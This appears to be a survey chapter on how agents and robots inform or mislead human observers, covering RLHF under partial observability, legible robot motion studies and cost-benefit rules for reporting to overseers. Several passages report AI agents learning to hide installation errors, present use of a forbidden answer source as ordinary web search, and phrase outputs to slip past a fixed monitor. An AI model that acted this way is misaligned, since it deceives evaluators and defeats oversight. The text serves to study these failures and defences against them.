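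Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can't tell her and can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Each removal is observation-interfering, since the full list contains more information about what is available. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she can learn which versions will work from the shorter list, but not from the full one.

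Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with what a person observes if it has no private information or can send the person any message without any drawback. They expect assistants that can send text to still have reasons to interfere, because real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

Some of the other reasons are less comfortable. In one example, a user is choosing between two computers, both optimised for ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between that type and one optimised for graphics processors, and it doesn't know which she prefers. Its best policy is to make one of the two look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. The assistant is misleading her to serve her better, and it doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preference.

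The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a user must choose between two command flags. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual page shows which flag is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With their standard setting, the user gets about 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual, because she makes more mistakes when the manual shows her that the difference is only 1.

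They describe the manual as longer and easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include its length. The summary wins only because it hides how little is sometimes at stake. They leave it to future experiments to test whether real readers behave this way.

They also simulated a person choosing among five products. She could see one attribute of each product, and the assistant could see another attribute of some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only made the outcome worse. The more private information it had, the more products it was worth hiding. If she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which meant making the choice for her.

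An overseer therefore can't judge an assistant by how much it shows her. A short list might come from a helpful assistant or from one that is hiding its mistakes, and to tell them apart she needs to know how the assistant decides what to leave out. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they have filtered something and let the user undo the filtering.

### Modelling the evaluator

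The failures in the logging examples happen partly because the training method wrongly assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues corrected this assumption by giving the method the evaluator's exact beliefs. They compared the two versions in four cases with a simulated evaluator, two from each example. The standard method chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method chose the best one in three.

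The NumPy example shows how the correction works. The evaluator's ratings of other logs are enough to determine the value of stopping after Python. Suppose that she rates a log with no mention of NumPy 0.5 above that value, and that the method is given her level of trust, 10%. A quiet success must then be worth 5 more than stopping. With the correct value, the agent learns to install NumPy quietly, even though the evaluator still can't see the installation.

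The failed case was the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, where the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has set errors to be hidden, so the observer's feedback determines only the average value of these two kinds of success. A method could rate a success with errors hidden far too high, rate one with errors visible correspondingly too low, and still fit all her feedback. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It also existed in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck.

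"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if an evaluator's feedback and beliefs leave no ambiguity about her values, small mistakes about her beliefs lead only to small mistakes about her values. But the proof assumes that she has a probability for every possible sequence of states, which no real person does. Lang and Forré instead assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. Suppose the hand only hovers in front of the ball, and she approves because she thinks it has grasped it. If developers know that she believed this, they can credit her approval to grasping rather than hovering.

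Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the observer's beliefs about the things she observes are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Developers don't have a list of these features, so the two also show that a broader model will do if it can represent everything the true one can. They propose building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is entirely theoretical, so it is unknown whether such a model would be accurate enough to prevent an agent from exploiting its errors.

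### Giving the evaluator a fuller view

Developers can also show the evaluator more. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators rate an AI consultant's advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users better than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers expect longer chains of consequences to require more elaborate simulations.

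Lang and colleagues suggest mixing easy ratings based on partial views with more laborious ones based on full views. The NumPy example gives a rough idea of how many laborious ratings this might take. Suppose an evaluator with 90% trust inspects the computer after a random share of attempts, and that training averages her ratings. She has to inspect about 58% of attempts before a quiet installation looks better than stopping. She could inspect fewer if she punished the agent for leaving a false impression as well as for failing to install NumPy.

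Li and colleagues tested both the problem and this kind of solution on three small language models. They trained the models on a search task, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The models could look up the correct answers in a source they weren't allowed to use. They used this source in fewer than 1% of cases before training and in nearly all cases afterwards. In 5% to 15% of cases, the models also presented the result as an ordinary web search.

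The results were less clear in a role-playing task, where a model had something to hide and a user asked about it. Training on a reward for good-looking answers made one model slightly more deceptive and the other two less deceptive. This is consistent with the theory, since an agent has no reason to deceive when honesty already looks best. The reward came from automatic scoring, so the experiment tests what happens when a reward misses part of the behaviour, not how people form beliefs.

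Li and colleagues then added a monitor, another language model that read the full record and had to cite evidence for each accusation. A separate model checked the evidence, and the agent lost reward for confirmed deception. Use of the forbidden source in the search task fell to zero. This worked because the monitor kept training along with the agent. Under a simpler monitor that stayed fixed, the two smaller models still used the source almost every time. Li and colleagues explain that once an evasive phrasing gets past a fixed monitor, training reinforces it. Access to the full record is therefore not enough if the agent can learn what the monitor misses.

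### Asking the agent

An evaluator who can't tell from the log whether the agent installed NumPy could ask the agent. Lang and colleagues also suggest asking, since truthful answers would bring her closer to seeing everything. But asking takes effort. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI and a person who each know something the other doesn't, and includes separate penalties for asking and for overseeing.

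The harder problem is that the agent's answer is also a display. If the evaluator rewards the agent for having installed NumPy and can't check whether it did, answering "yes" gets more reward than "no" whatever the agent did. Developers would have to reward honesty separately from the work, or find out what the agent believes without relying on what it chooses to say. The latter would require translating the agent's internal representation of the world into terms people understand, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

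An experiment with models from OpenAI's o3 line suggests that more training can make a model's answers depend more on the evaluator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested an early and a late version from reinforcement learning under two beliefs. The first was that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and the second reversed these roles. It measured how often the models fabricated reports in one task and broke an explicit promise in another. In both tasks, the early version behaved much the same under either belief, while the late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader would reward.

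## What user studies found about people watching legible robots

In the worked example with two cups, the observer is a formula, and a small bend in the arm's path greatly raises the probability it assigns to the target. Since 2013, researchers have tested legible motion on real people, first with videos and later beside working robots. People often guess a robot's goal sooner when it moves legibly, but the benefit is less dependable than the formula suggests, and it doesn't always lead to a better result for the person or the task.

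### Guessing the goal from a video

For the original test, Dragan, Srinivasa and a colleague recruited 432 people online. They filmed a dot, the robot HERB and a human each making a direct reach and an exaggerated reach towards one of two neighbouring objects. They kept HERB's timing, elbow and fingers the same in both reaches so that only the path differed, and cropped out the human's head so that nobody could follow the gaze.

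Some participants watched a single slowed-down video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Early correct guesses scored highest. Exaggerated reaches averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. The difference between the reaches was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. One reason may be that the two paths weren't very different. By the formula, HERB's exaggerated reach had a legibility score of 0.67 and its direct reach 0.63. In the later test with a dot and much larger detours, the amount of exaggeration explained about a fifth of the variation.

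The benefit was clear for the dot and HERB but weaker for the human. People who watched the human's exaggerated reach usually guessed right but waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that we have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes us doubt our guess.

The other participants, who knew the goal in advance, drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated how well it matched. They rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this difference came from the dot and the human. For HERB, the only robot arm in the study, the formula for what people expect was wrong, because many people had drawn something closer to the exaggerated reach.

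In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) designed a planner that steers a mobile robot away from movements it would also make if it were going to someone else. They had 132 people watch videos of a simulated robot waiter as if from a seat in a restaurant, and asked whether it was coming to them or to the person at the side. During the first and second quarters of the route, people were right significantly more often with the legible planner than with an ordinary one. In the third quarter the two planners did equally well, presumably because the robot's position by then made its destination obvious. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gave early answers more weight, the legible planner scored between 0.75 and 0.85 and the ordinary one between 0.5 and 0.6.

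A robot's movement in a restaurant can't be equally clear to everyone watching. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni developed a method that places a robot's legible movements where one particular diner can see them, and tested it online with 300 people. According to Amirian and colleagues, these paths helped the intended diner guess the robot's goal but could make it harder for other diners to do so.

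### Filling tea orders with a robot

People who work with a robot have to act on their guesses about what it will do. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Participants could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

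Each participant worked with three kinds of robot motion: direct, legible, and functional, which came from a standard planner and may twist and wander on the way. Each round had four orders. In the first, the two possible cups stood far apart. In the third, they stood close together and further from the robot, so a direct reach was ambiguous for much of its length. In the second and fourth, the participant already knew which cup was left.

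In the ambiguous order, people identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with direct motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. In the first order, legible motion made no difference, as the formula predicts for cups that are far apart.

Most of the people also put their last ingredient on the tray sooner in the ambiguous order, but the average saving was no longer statistically significant. Dragan and colleagues saw in the recordings that some people who had picked the right cup early then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure, losing part of their head start. Even a full head start wouldn't have completed the order any sooner, because the robot took longer to do its part than the people took to do theirs.

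The 33% also comes from a comparison that favored legible motion. Dragan and colleagues made every reach last equally long to isolate the effect of the path's shape, so the arm moved faster along the longer legible path. A robot that can't speed up would lose some of this advantage. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, reaches with legible assistance took 12% longer.

Functional motion was much worse than either alternative. The researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible, to show what happens when a planner accidentally produces misleading motion. The comparison therefore shows how bad functional motion can be, but not how bad it usually is.

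### When exaggeration doesn't help

A detour that in theory makes a robot's goal clearer can make that goal harder for people to see. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, began by observing how people show each other what they are reaching for. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles, sometimes while the experimenter was busy with his laptop and sometimes while he watched. When he watched, they tried to show him which bottle they wanted through movement alone. Their reaches then took 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and they opened their hands earlier. Most of them also changed how they grasped some of the bottles, for instance by taking the farther one from the top. They rarely made a noticeable detour. In a pilot with five other people, only two exaggerated their movements strongly, and both already knew the research.

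Kebüde and colleagues then tested every combination of these habits on a simulated robot arm. Thirty people each watched 96 videos and stopped each one as soon as they thought they knew the target. Their score for each video was the fraction they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better.

| How the arm reached | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plainly | 0.53 |
| With a detour | 0.63 |
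| With a different grasp | 0.52 |
| With a detour and a different grasp | 0.49 |
| With all four habits | 0.44 |

The detour, whether used alone or in combination, made people slower or less accurate unless the grasp also changed. Using everything at once gave the best result.

The study by Kebüde and colleagues is good evidence that a detour can backfire, but it doesn't show that the paths Dragan recommends would backfire. Kebüde and colleagues copied the detour from one person's reach instead of calculating it for the viewer. It always went sideways, and people saw it from across the table on a flat screen, where depth is hard to judge. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that an exaggeration conveys much less when it is planned without regard to the observer's viewpoint.

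Kebüde and colleagues also review two earlier comparisons that raise doubts about curved paths. In one, straight motions conveyed the goal better than curved ones. The other, *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016), compared several designs, including Dragan's. According to the review, none was best overall, and simple or straight motions could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. Straight motion isn't always the same as predictable motion, because the most efficient movement for a robot's joints may carry its hand along a curve. A designer may therefore be able to make an arm easier to read by straightening the path of its hand, without adding a detour.

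All these experiments test only a few movements, so a method can look good or bad because of which ones were chosen. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tried to avoid this by designing a set of movements by hand and asking people to guess the target of each. They then checked whether ten formulas from six papers, including Dragan's, gave high scores to the movements people found clear.

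In the first test, 640 people online watched a real robot arm reach for one of three objects. Each person saw one of eight movements, stopped a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through and then shown in full. Most formulas agreed only moderately with the human guesses, with rank correlations of around 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The only one that did much better uses people's guesses as an input. Human designers also had trouble. One movement that the researchers had planned in discussions with colleagues misled most viewers at first, as did one they had designed to mislead.

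Even the moderate agreement may overstate how well some of the formulas measure legibility. People guess better when they have seen more of a movement, so a formula's scores can correlate with their guesses simply because it scores longer clips higher. Conversely, several formulas that penalise length were negatively correlated with the guesses. Wallkötter and colleagues attribute this to the penalty rather than to the part of the formula that measures legibility.

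The second test had 102 viewers and used a simulated arm, four objects and three camera angles. Dragan's formula was negatively correlated with the viewers' guesses because it rated a straight movement as clearer than one that people found easier to read. That would be a serious failure if it were typical, but the test included only two movements, so the result depends on a single comparison. The viewing angle also changed how often people guessed correctly, and most of the formulas ignore it. Together, the results suggest that a robot can use such a formula to propose a legible path, but that its designer should test the path on people before relying on it.

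### Which fact the robot makes clear

The robot's partner in the tea task needed to know its goal, but people in Goyal and colleagues' hallway studies needed to know which side the robot would pass on. In the first study, 45 people from a university carried stickers back and forth along a mock hallway 2 metres wide. Each person met five versions of the robot head-on, six times each. One version made its destination clear, three made clear which side they would pass on, and one did not try to make anything clear.

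Goyal and colleagues measured how long before their closest point in each encounter the robot and the person had settled on paths that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did, and asked people to rate its competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot made clear | Way clear before passing | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence |
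|---|---|---|---|
| The side already emerging, which it exaggerated | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.8 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.7 |
| A side chosen at random and then fixed | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.1 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.1 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.6 |

At the person and robot's combined speed of about 1.4 metres per second, the best version settled the encounter when they were more than two metres apart, compared with less than half a metre for the silent robot. People also changed speed less with all three versions that signalled a side.

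A robot that made its destination clear in a hallway did no better than one that made nothing clear, and it did significantly less of the avoiding. People already knew it was going to the other end. Heading straight there kept the robot in the middle of the hallway, and some people complained that it ignored where they were.

Communication may not explain all of the advantage of signalling a side. If a robot swerves early, it and the person are on course to pass safely sooner, whether or not the person has understood the signal. The two adaptive versions also gave way to people as well as signalling. The version with a random side helps separate these effects, because it didn't choose its side to suit the person. It went against the usual side about half the time, and the way was still clear about a second earlier than with the silent robot. People also did at least three quarters of the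 avoiding in every version, so they must have been responding to something. Still, Goyal and colleagues accept that with the adaptive robots they can't fully separate the effect of a clear signal from that of considerate behaviour.

The second study tested whether legible motion still works on people who are paying attention to something else. Another 45 people walked the same hallway and met three of the robots while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The way was clear 2.35 seconds before they passed the robot that exaggerated the emerging side, 1.78 seconds before they passed the one that chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, and 0.81 seconds before they passed the silent one. People also changed speed less abruptly beside the exaggerating robot than beside the silent one.

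The distracted people walked more slowly, which may explain why all the times were longer than in the first study. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to help distracted people more, although their formula implies that a distracted observer learns less from any movement. They found no evidence that distraction changed the size of the benefit in either direction. They suggest that distracted people respond to simple cues at the edge of their vision without working out what the robot intends. A robot that moves aside early may also help even a person who has barely noticed it.

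### What people did and what they said

When people were distracted, their ratings no longer differed significantly between the three robots, but their own movements still did. Someone relying on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that legible motion didn't help distracted people.

Even when people weren't distracted, their answers to the most direct question didn't differ significantly between the five versions. Goyal and colleagues asked them how far they agreed that they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go. The wording may explain this result, since the robot was always heading for the far end of the hallway. The researchers added the measures of timing and of the robot's share of the avoiding only after this question had shown no difference, so a new study should test whether those results hold.

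The tea study found a similar gap between performance and ratings. People identified the cup much faster when the motion was legible, but their ratings of legibility, fluency, trust and safety didn't differ significantly between legible and direct motion. A difference did appear when they were asked to choose between the programs. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible one, and people chose it significantly more often as the easiest and fastest. Rating scales may miss differences that people notice when they compare two robots directly.

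Viewers' confidence and accuracy do not always rise together. In Takayama and colleagues' study, viewers felt surer of what the robot was doing but did not describe its intention more accurately. Cohen and colleagues found that body movement made people right more often but slightly less confident. Neither confidence nor approval is a reliable substitute for checking whether people drew the right conclusion.

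People's explanations of what they saw were unreliable too. They tended to give the same motion high ratings both for being easy to read and for matching what they would have predicted (the correlation was 0.91). Dragan and colleagues had expected people to find the legible motion easier to read but less predictable. Some people called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient", and some wrongly thought that the direct motion had started towards the other cup. The practice round had used direct motion, so participants had no reason to expect detours.

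Dragan and colleagues suspected that participants were rationalising, assuming a motion was natural because it made the task easy. To test this, they asked 16 people online to imagine how the robot would reach and then choose the video that matched better. These people didn't need to infer the goal, and they picked the direct motion about 70% of the time. That fits the explanation, but the online group also watched videos, whereas the earlier participants worked with the robot.

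Because people rationalise, those who benefit from a robot's detours may not notice them, which should reassure a designer who worries that detours will seem strange. For the same reason, a designer can't find out whether a robot is predictable by asking people who have just found it helpful.

Some participants also saw purpose in movements that had none. The functional motion wandered because its planner searches for a path partly at random, but some people thought the robot was looking around before it chose a cup, and one said it had "tricked" them. One person liked this program best, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three. An observer who sees a strange movement may credit the robot with thinking or suspect it of deception.

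### Correcting a robot that makes mistakes

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legible motion helps overseers notice when a robot is about to do the wrong thing and stop it. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they chose. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that each successful placement would earn them more money, but it followed a fixed script and everyone received the full amount.

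Half of the participants supervised a competent robot that would have succeeded in 75% of trials without help, and half supervised an incompetent one that would have succeeded in 25%. In each half, ten people saw predictable motion, ten saw legible motion, and ten saw deliberately illegible motion, in which the robot first headed towards the wrong holes.

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that people corrected a legible robot earlier or made fewer mistakes about when to step in, though they had expected both. People first corrected the competent robot after an average of 13.6 seconds when its motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. For the incompetent robot, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds. Legibility had no significant effect on how often people missed a failure or corrected a movement that would have succeeded. Even the illegible motion didn't lead to significantly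 more of these errors.

The timing of the corrections suggests why. With legible and predictable motion, the arm had on average only 4% to 16% of its path left when people first took hold of it. Legible motion is most useful early, but these people mostly waited until near the end, when any path makes the goal clear. They had little reason to hurry, because a late correction earned as much as an early one. Legible motion might matter more if the robot could do damage before it finished moving.

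Legible motion could also only partly reveal the failures in the study. In half of them, the robot was heading for a hole of the wrong colour, which a bend in the path can show. In the other half, it was going to put the shape down near the right hole instead of in it, and a path that clearly points to a hole does little to reveal that the robot will miss it by a few centimetres. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

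Wang and colleagues did find one difference between legible and predictable motion. People who pushed the arm harder or for longer generally made more precise corrections, but this link was weaker when the incompetent robot moved legibly. They therefore suggest that designers consider predictable motion for a robot that makes many mistakes. That goes further than the result supports, because a weaker link between effort and precision doesn't mean the corrections were less precise. The analysis also treated all of a person's corrections as independent, which can make a chance difference look significant.

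The robot's competence seemed to matter far more than its legibility. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11% of the incompetent robot's failures and only 3% of the competent one's. They also report unnecessary corrections in 10% of the trials in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the incompetent one. They had predicted the reverse, and they suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

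These figures don't fit together as published, however. The incompetent robot was set to fail in 48 of its 64 trials. If people missed 11% of those failures, they left about 5 failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so failures made up about a quarter of the trials they left alone. Wang and colleagues put that share at 4%. If we swap the labels of the two robots, the same calculation gives about 4% for one and 9% for the other, close to the reported 4% and 7%, so a labelling error would explain the mismatch. If so, people missed a larger share of the failures by the robot they had reason to trust, as the researchers first predicted. A designer would need to know which version is right, because the two call for opposite precautions. Under either version, the study shows no clear benefit from legibility.

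Supervising the robot in this study is also quite different from using Liu and colleagues' assistive arm, where legible motion reduced the user's effort by 27%. The arm's user steers continuously, so recognising a correct guess earlier can save her work, whereas the person watching the shapes does nothing until she decides to step in. Early information is more useful to people who have early decisions to make, such as the arm's user and the partner in the tea task.

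Few other experiments have put people in charge of a legible robot, and the studies of people working or walking near one were all short. The tea task had four orders per round, and each person spent about 80 seconds with each version of the hallway robot. The hallway participants were 22 or 23 years old on average and fairly familiar with robots, and for safety their robot never moved faster than 0.33 metres per second. A person who works with the same arm every day might come to expect its detours and understand them immediately, or might learn to read its direct reaches just as well. Dragan and colleagues left the question of how people's expectations change over time to future work.

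## What informing costs and when the cost is repaid

Reaches with Liu and colleagues' assistive arm took 12% longer but 27% less effort. Whether that trade is justified depends on how much a user minds waiting an extra second and how tiring she finds the joystick. In the tea task, people recognised a cup 33% sooner, but this helps little if the robot is the slower partner anyway.

### Who pays

Informing an observer can take time and energy away from the task, and it can add risk, as when a robot arm swings close to an obstacle to make its goal clear. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) describes a planner that favoured plans people would find understandable. Its plans had costs about 10% higher than those of a planner that considered only cost.

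The agent also needs extra computation, because it has to work out what the observer will think as well as what to do. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that searches through possible corrections to a person's beliefs. On one robot bartender problem, the search took 19 seconds when the person was wrong about two things and 93 minutes when she was wrong about ten.

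Informing also takes the observer's attention. *GOMA* (2024) cites models of teamwork in which too much communication makes the team perform worse. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, studied what makes a conversation with a language agent tiring. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of transcripts in which the agent had asked equally many questions. A score for unnecessary questions correctly predicted which conversation they found more tiring 74% of the time, while the number of words in the questions did so only 57% of the time, little better than chance. The study covered only questions, but it suggests that a short report an overseer doesn't need may tire her more than a longer one she does need.

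### A simple decision rule

As an illustration, we can put the benefit on one side and the costs on the other. The agent should inform the observer when

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > c_A + c_O$$

Here $p_0$ is the observer's chance of making an error without the information, $p_1$ is her chance with it, and $L$ is the loss from an error. The agent's cost is $c_A$, which includes any delay to the task, and the observer's cost is $c_O$.

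Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to accept a coding agent's change, and a wrong decision takes 60 minutes to fix. A report takes 3 minutes in total to write and read. If the report cuts her chance of error from 10% to 4%, it saves 6% of 60 minutes, or 3.6 minutes on average, so it is worth writing. If it cuts the chance only from 5% to 3%, it saves 1.2 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. The report breaks even when it lowers her chance of error by five percentage points.

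This treats a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of hers. If writing takes one minute and reading takes two, counting only her time reduces the total to two minutes, which is still too much to justify the second report.

The rule is a simple relative of the *value of information*, a concept from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply that concept to the reverse case, in which a language agent decides whether to ask the user a question. The agent estimates how much the answer would improve its final choice on average, and asks only if that improvement exceeds the cost of the question. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

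In both cases, information has value only if it can change a decision. A report that arrives after the overseer can no longer act has no value under the rule, however much she learns from it. But a report can be useful without telling her anything new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that explanations can help people who already have the relevant facts but struggle to form beliefs from them or to choose the best action.

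### What changes the sum

The rule as written counts only errors, but information can also save the overseer time. If the second report saves two minutes of searching through logs, its benefit rises from 1.2 to 3.2 minutes, which is just enough to justify it.

Early information saves more time when one mistake spoils the steps that follow. Say an agent goes wrong five minutes into a 30-minute task. If the user finds out at the end, the agent has to redo 25 minutes of work. If the agent stops after ten minutes so the user can check, it has to redo only five. A one-minute check therefore saves time overall if it catches such a mistake more than once in 20 tasks.

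Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that schedules checks to minimise expected total time, including time spent finding an error, correcting it and redoing later steps. When 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The comparison supports checking partway through more than it supports this particular schedule, since evenly spaced checks might have done as well.

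Repetition matters when a one-time effort brings a benefit every time. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes designing a standard report that takes one minute to write and read instead of three. For the more useful report in the example, this saves two minutes each time and recovers the 20 minutes after ten reports. The less useful one now gains 0.2 minutes each time, so it needs 100 reports.

An observer's trust also changes over repeated interactions. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes a robot that first behaves as people expect, then relies on the trust it has built to act more efficiently, even in ways they would find puzzling. This saves effort if the trust is deserved, but an overseer who trusts the robot may be slower to notice when something has gone wrong.

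Whether a report to several observers is worth sending depends on how many of them have a decision to make. Suppose five people read the more useful report, which takes one minute to write and two minutes for each person to read, or 11 minutes in total. If each uses it for a decision of her own, the gain is 18 minutes. If only one has a decision to make, the gain is 3.6 minutes, less than the time spent, so the agent should send the report only to her.

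Irreversible harm makes informing worthwhile far more often. If a wrong decision deletes data that would take 50 hours to recreate, cutting the chance of error from 5% to 3% saves an expected 60 minutes. Even cutting it by a tenth of a percentage point would make up for the three minutes. If nothing could repair the damage, there may be no sensible value for $L$, and an overseer could reasonably insist on a report before every such action.

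### Behaving as expected or explaining a better plan

Researchers in automated planning study a similar choice that an agent faces when the observer is wrong about its situation. Their standard example resembles Persiani and Hellström's scout robot, except that the commander's map of the damaged building predates the disaster. The robot can take a worse route that makes sense to her (an *explicable* plan), or take its best route and correct her map.

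Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati let the robot combine the two. Their planner looks for a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $E$ that minimise

$$|E| + \alpha\,\big[\,C(\pi) - C^*\,\big]$$

where $|E|$ is the number of corrections, $C(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan and $C^*$ is the cost of the robot's cheapest plan. The chosen plan must also be the best one on the commander's map once she has the corrections. The designer sets $\alpha$. At zero, the robot does whatever needs the least explaining, and at high values it takes its cheapest route and explains it.

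The paper reports these averages for the plans in its user study:

| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | none | 16 |

The averages come from different sets of problems, but treating them as three options for one problem shows how $\alpha$ affects the choice. The lowest-cost plan scores 2.5, the balanced plan $1 + 3\alpha$ and the explicable plan $10.5\alpha$, where lower is better. The robot should therefore choose the explicable plan if $\alpha$ is below about 0.13, the balanced plan if $\alpha$ is between 0.13 and 0.5, and the lowest-cost plan with an explanation if $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

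In the study, 27 people played the commander. They earned points for judging correctly whether a plan was the best available, and lost a few for each explanation they requested. They requested explanations about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's optimal ones, because both looked wrong on their maps. Balanced plans therefore shortened the explanation without making people less likely to want one. People requested explanations less often for explicable plans, but still did so about a third of the time, even though these plans were the best possible on their maps. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the difficulty of checking a route. Their formula includes only the robot's costs, and they recommend adding the effort a person needs to analyse the plan and the explanation.

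*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats each explanation as an action in the plan, with its own cost. The planner can then compare the cost of sending a message with that of walking further or clearing rubble. It can also use ordinary actions that happen to inform the observer.

In their example, the commander wrongly believes that fire blocks the robot's best route and that another passage, which is in fact blocked, is clear. Each move costs 10, and going through a door costs 20. If a message costs 1, the robot corrects both mistakes and takes its best route, for a total of 82. If a message costs 100, that plan would cost 280, so the robot instead goes through a door that the commander thinks is locked. Opening the door shows her that it isn't, so the robot needs only one message, about the blocked passage. This route costs about 100 without the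 message and 200 with it. With these costs, the robot should change routes once a message costs more than about 20.

Sreedharan and colleagues also tried penalizing plans that look wasteful to the commander instead of ruling them out. The robot then went through the door and sent no message. That is fine if the commander only needs to know that the robot will arrive, but if she is also judging how well it plans, she will underrate it.

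Computation is still an obstacle. The method solved 39 of 75 standard test problems within the time limit, and an earlier method solved 22.

### Changing the surroundings once

Sometimes a designer can make efficient behaviour clear by changing the environment. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020), a robot waiter can't fit between two tables and has to go around them. The customers don't know this, so its route surprises them. If the restaurant puts up barriers between the tables, customers expect the detour.

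To decide whether barriers are worthwhile, the planner minimises a weighted sum of surprise, design cost and the robot's own effort over $T$ visits:

$$\alpha\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\,I + \beta D + \kappa\, T\, C$$

$I$ is the surprise caused by the first visit, $D$ is the one-time cost of the redesign, and $C$ is the cost of the robot's route. The designer chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$. $\gamma$ sets how slowly the surprise wears off. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, ten visits cause 6.5 times as much surprise in total as one visit, and fifty visits cause only about ten times as much.

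The surprise from one visit grows exponentially with the difference in length between the robot's route and the route people expect. Suppose the robot's route is four steps longer, which gives a surprise of $e^4$, or about 55, and that $\alpha$ is 1 and the barriers have a weighted cost of 60. For one visit, the restaurant should not add barriers. For ten visits, the surprise adds up to about 356, so the barriers are clearly worth adding. The robot takes the same route either way, so its effort doesn't affect the choice. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner showed the same pattern, choosing no barriers for one visit and two for ten.

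More repetition doesn't always make redesign worthwhile. In a delivery problem, the available changes made the robot's behaviour clearer by requiring the driver to leave the truck before anyone loaded or unloaded it. The planner adopted such changes for short periods but not for 50 repetitions. By then, people would mostly have stopped being surprised, but every delivery would still have required the extra steps.

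Across 20 simulated problems of each type, redesign reduced surprise by 85% for stacking blocks, with plans about 10% longer. For deliveries, it reduced surprise by 29% to 39%, with plans 8% to 15% longer. For moving around a grid, it reduced surprise by 59% with plans no longer than before, because the redesign was telling people that the robot couldn't move diagonally in certain places. That notice is still a message, but the designer needs to send it only once. Kulkarni and colleagues assumed the rate at which surprise fades and didn't measure it in people.

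### Can the agent estimate the costs and benefits?

An agent rarely knows the quantities in the decision rule. It would have to estimate how likely the observer is to err with and without the information, how bad the error would be, and how much she values her attention. The planning methods avoid part of this problem by assuming that the robot knows exactly what the observer believes.

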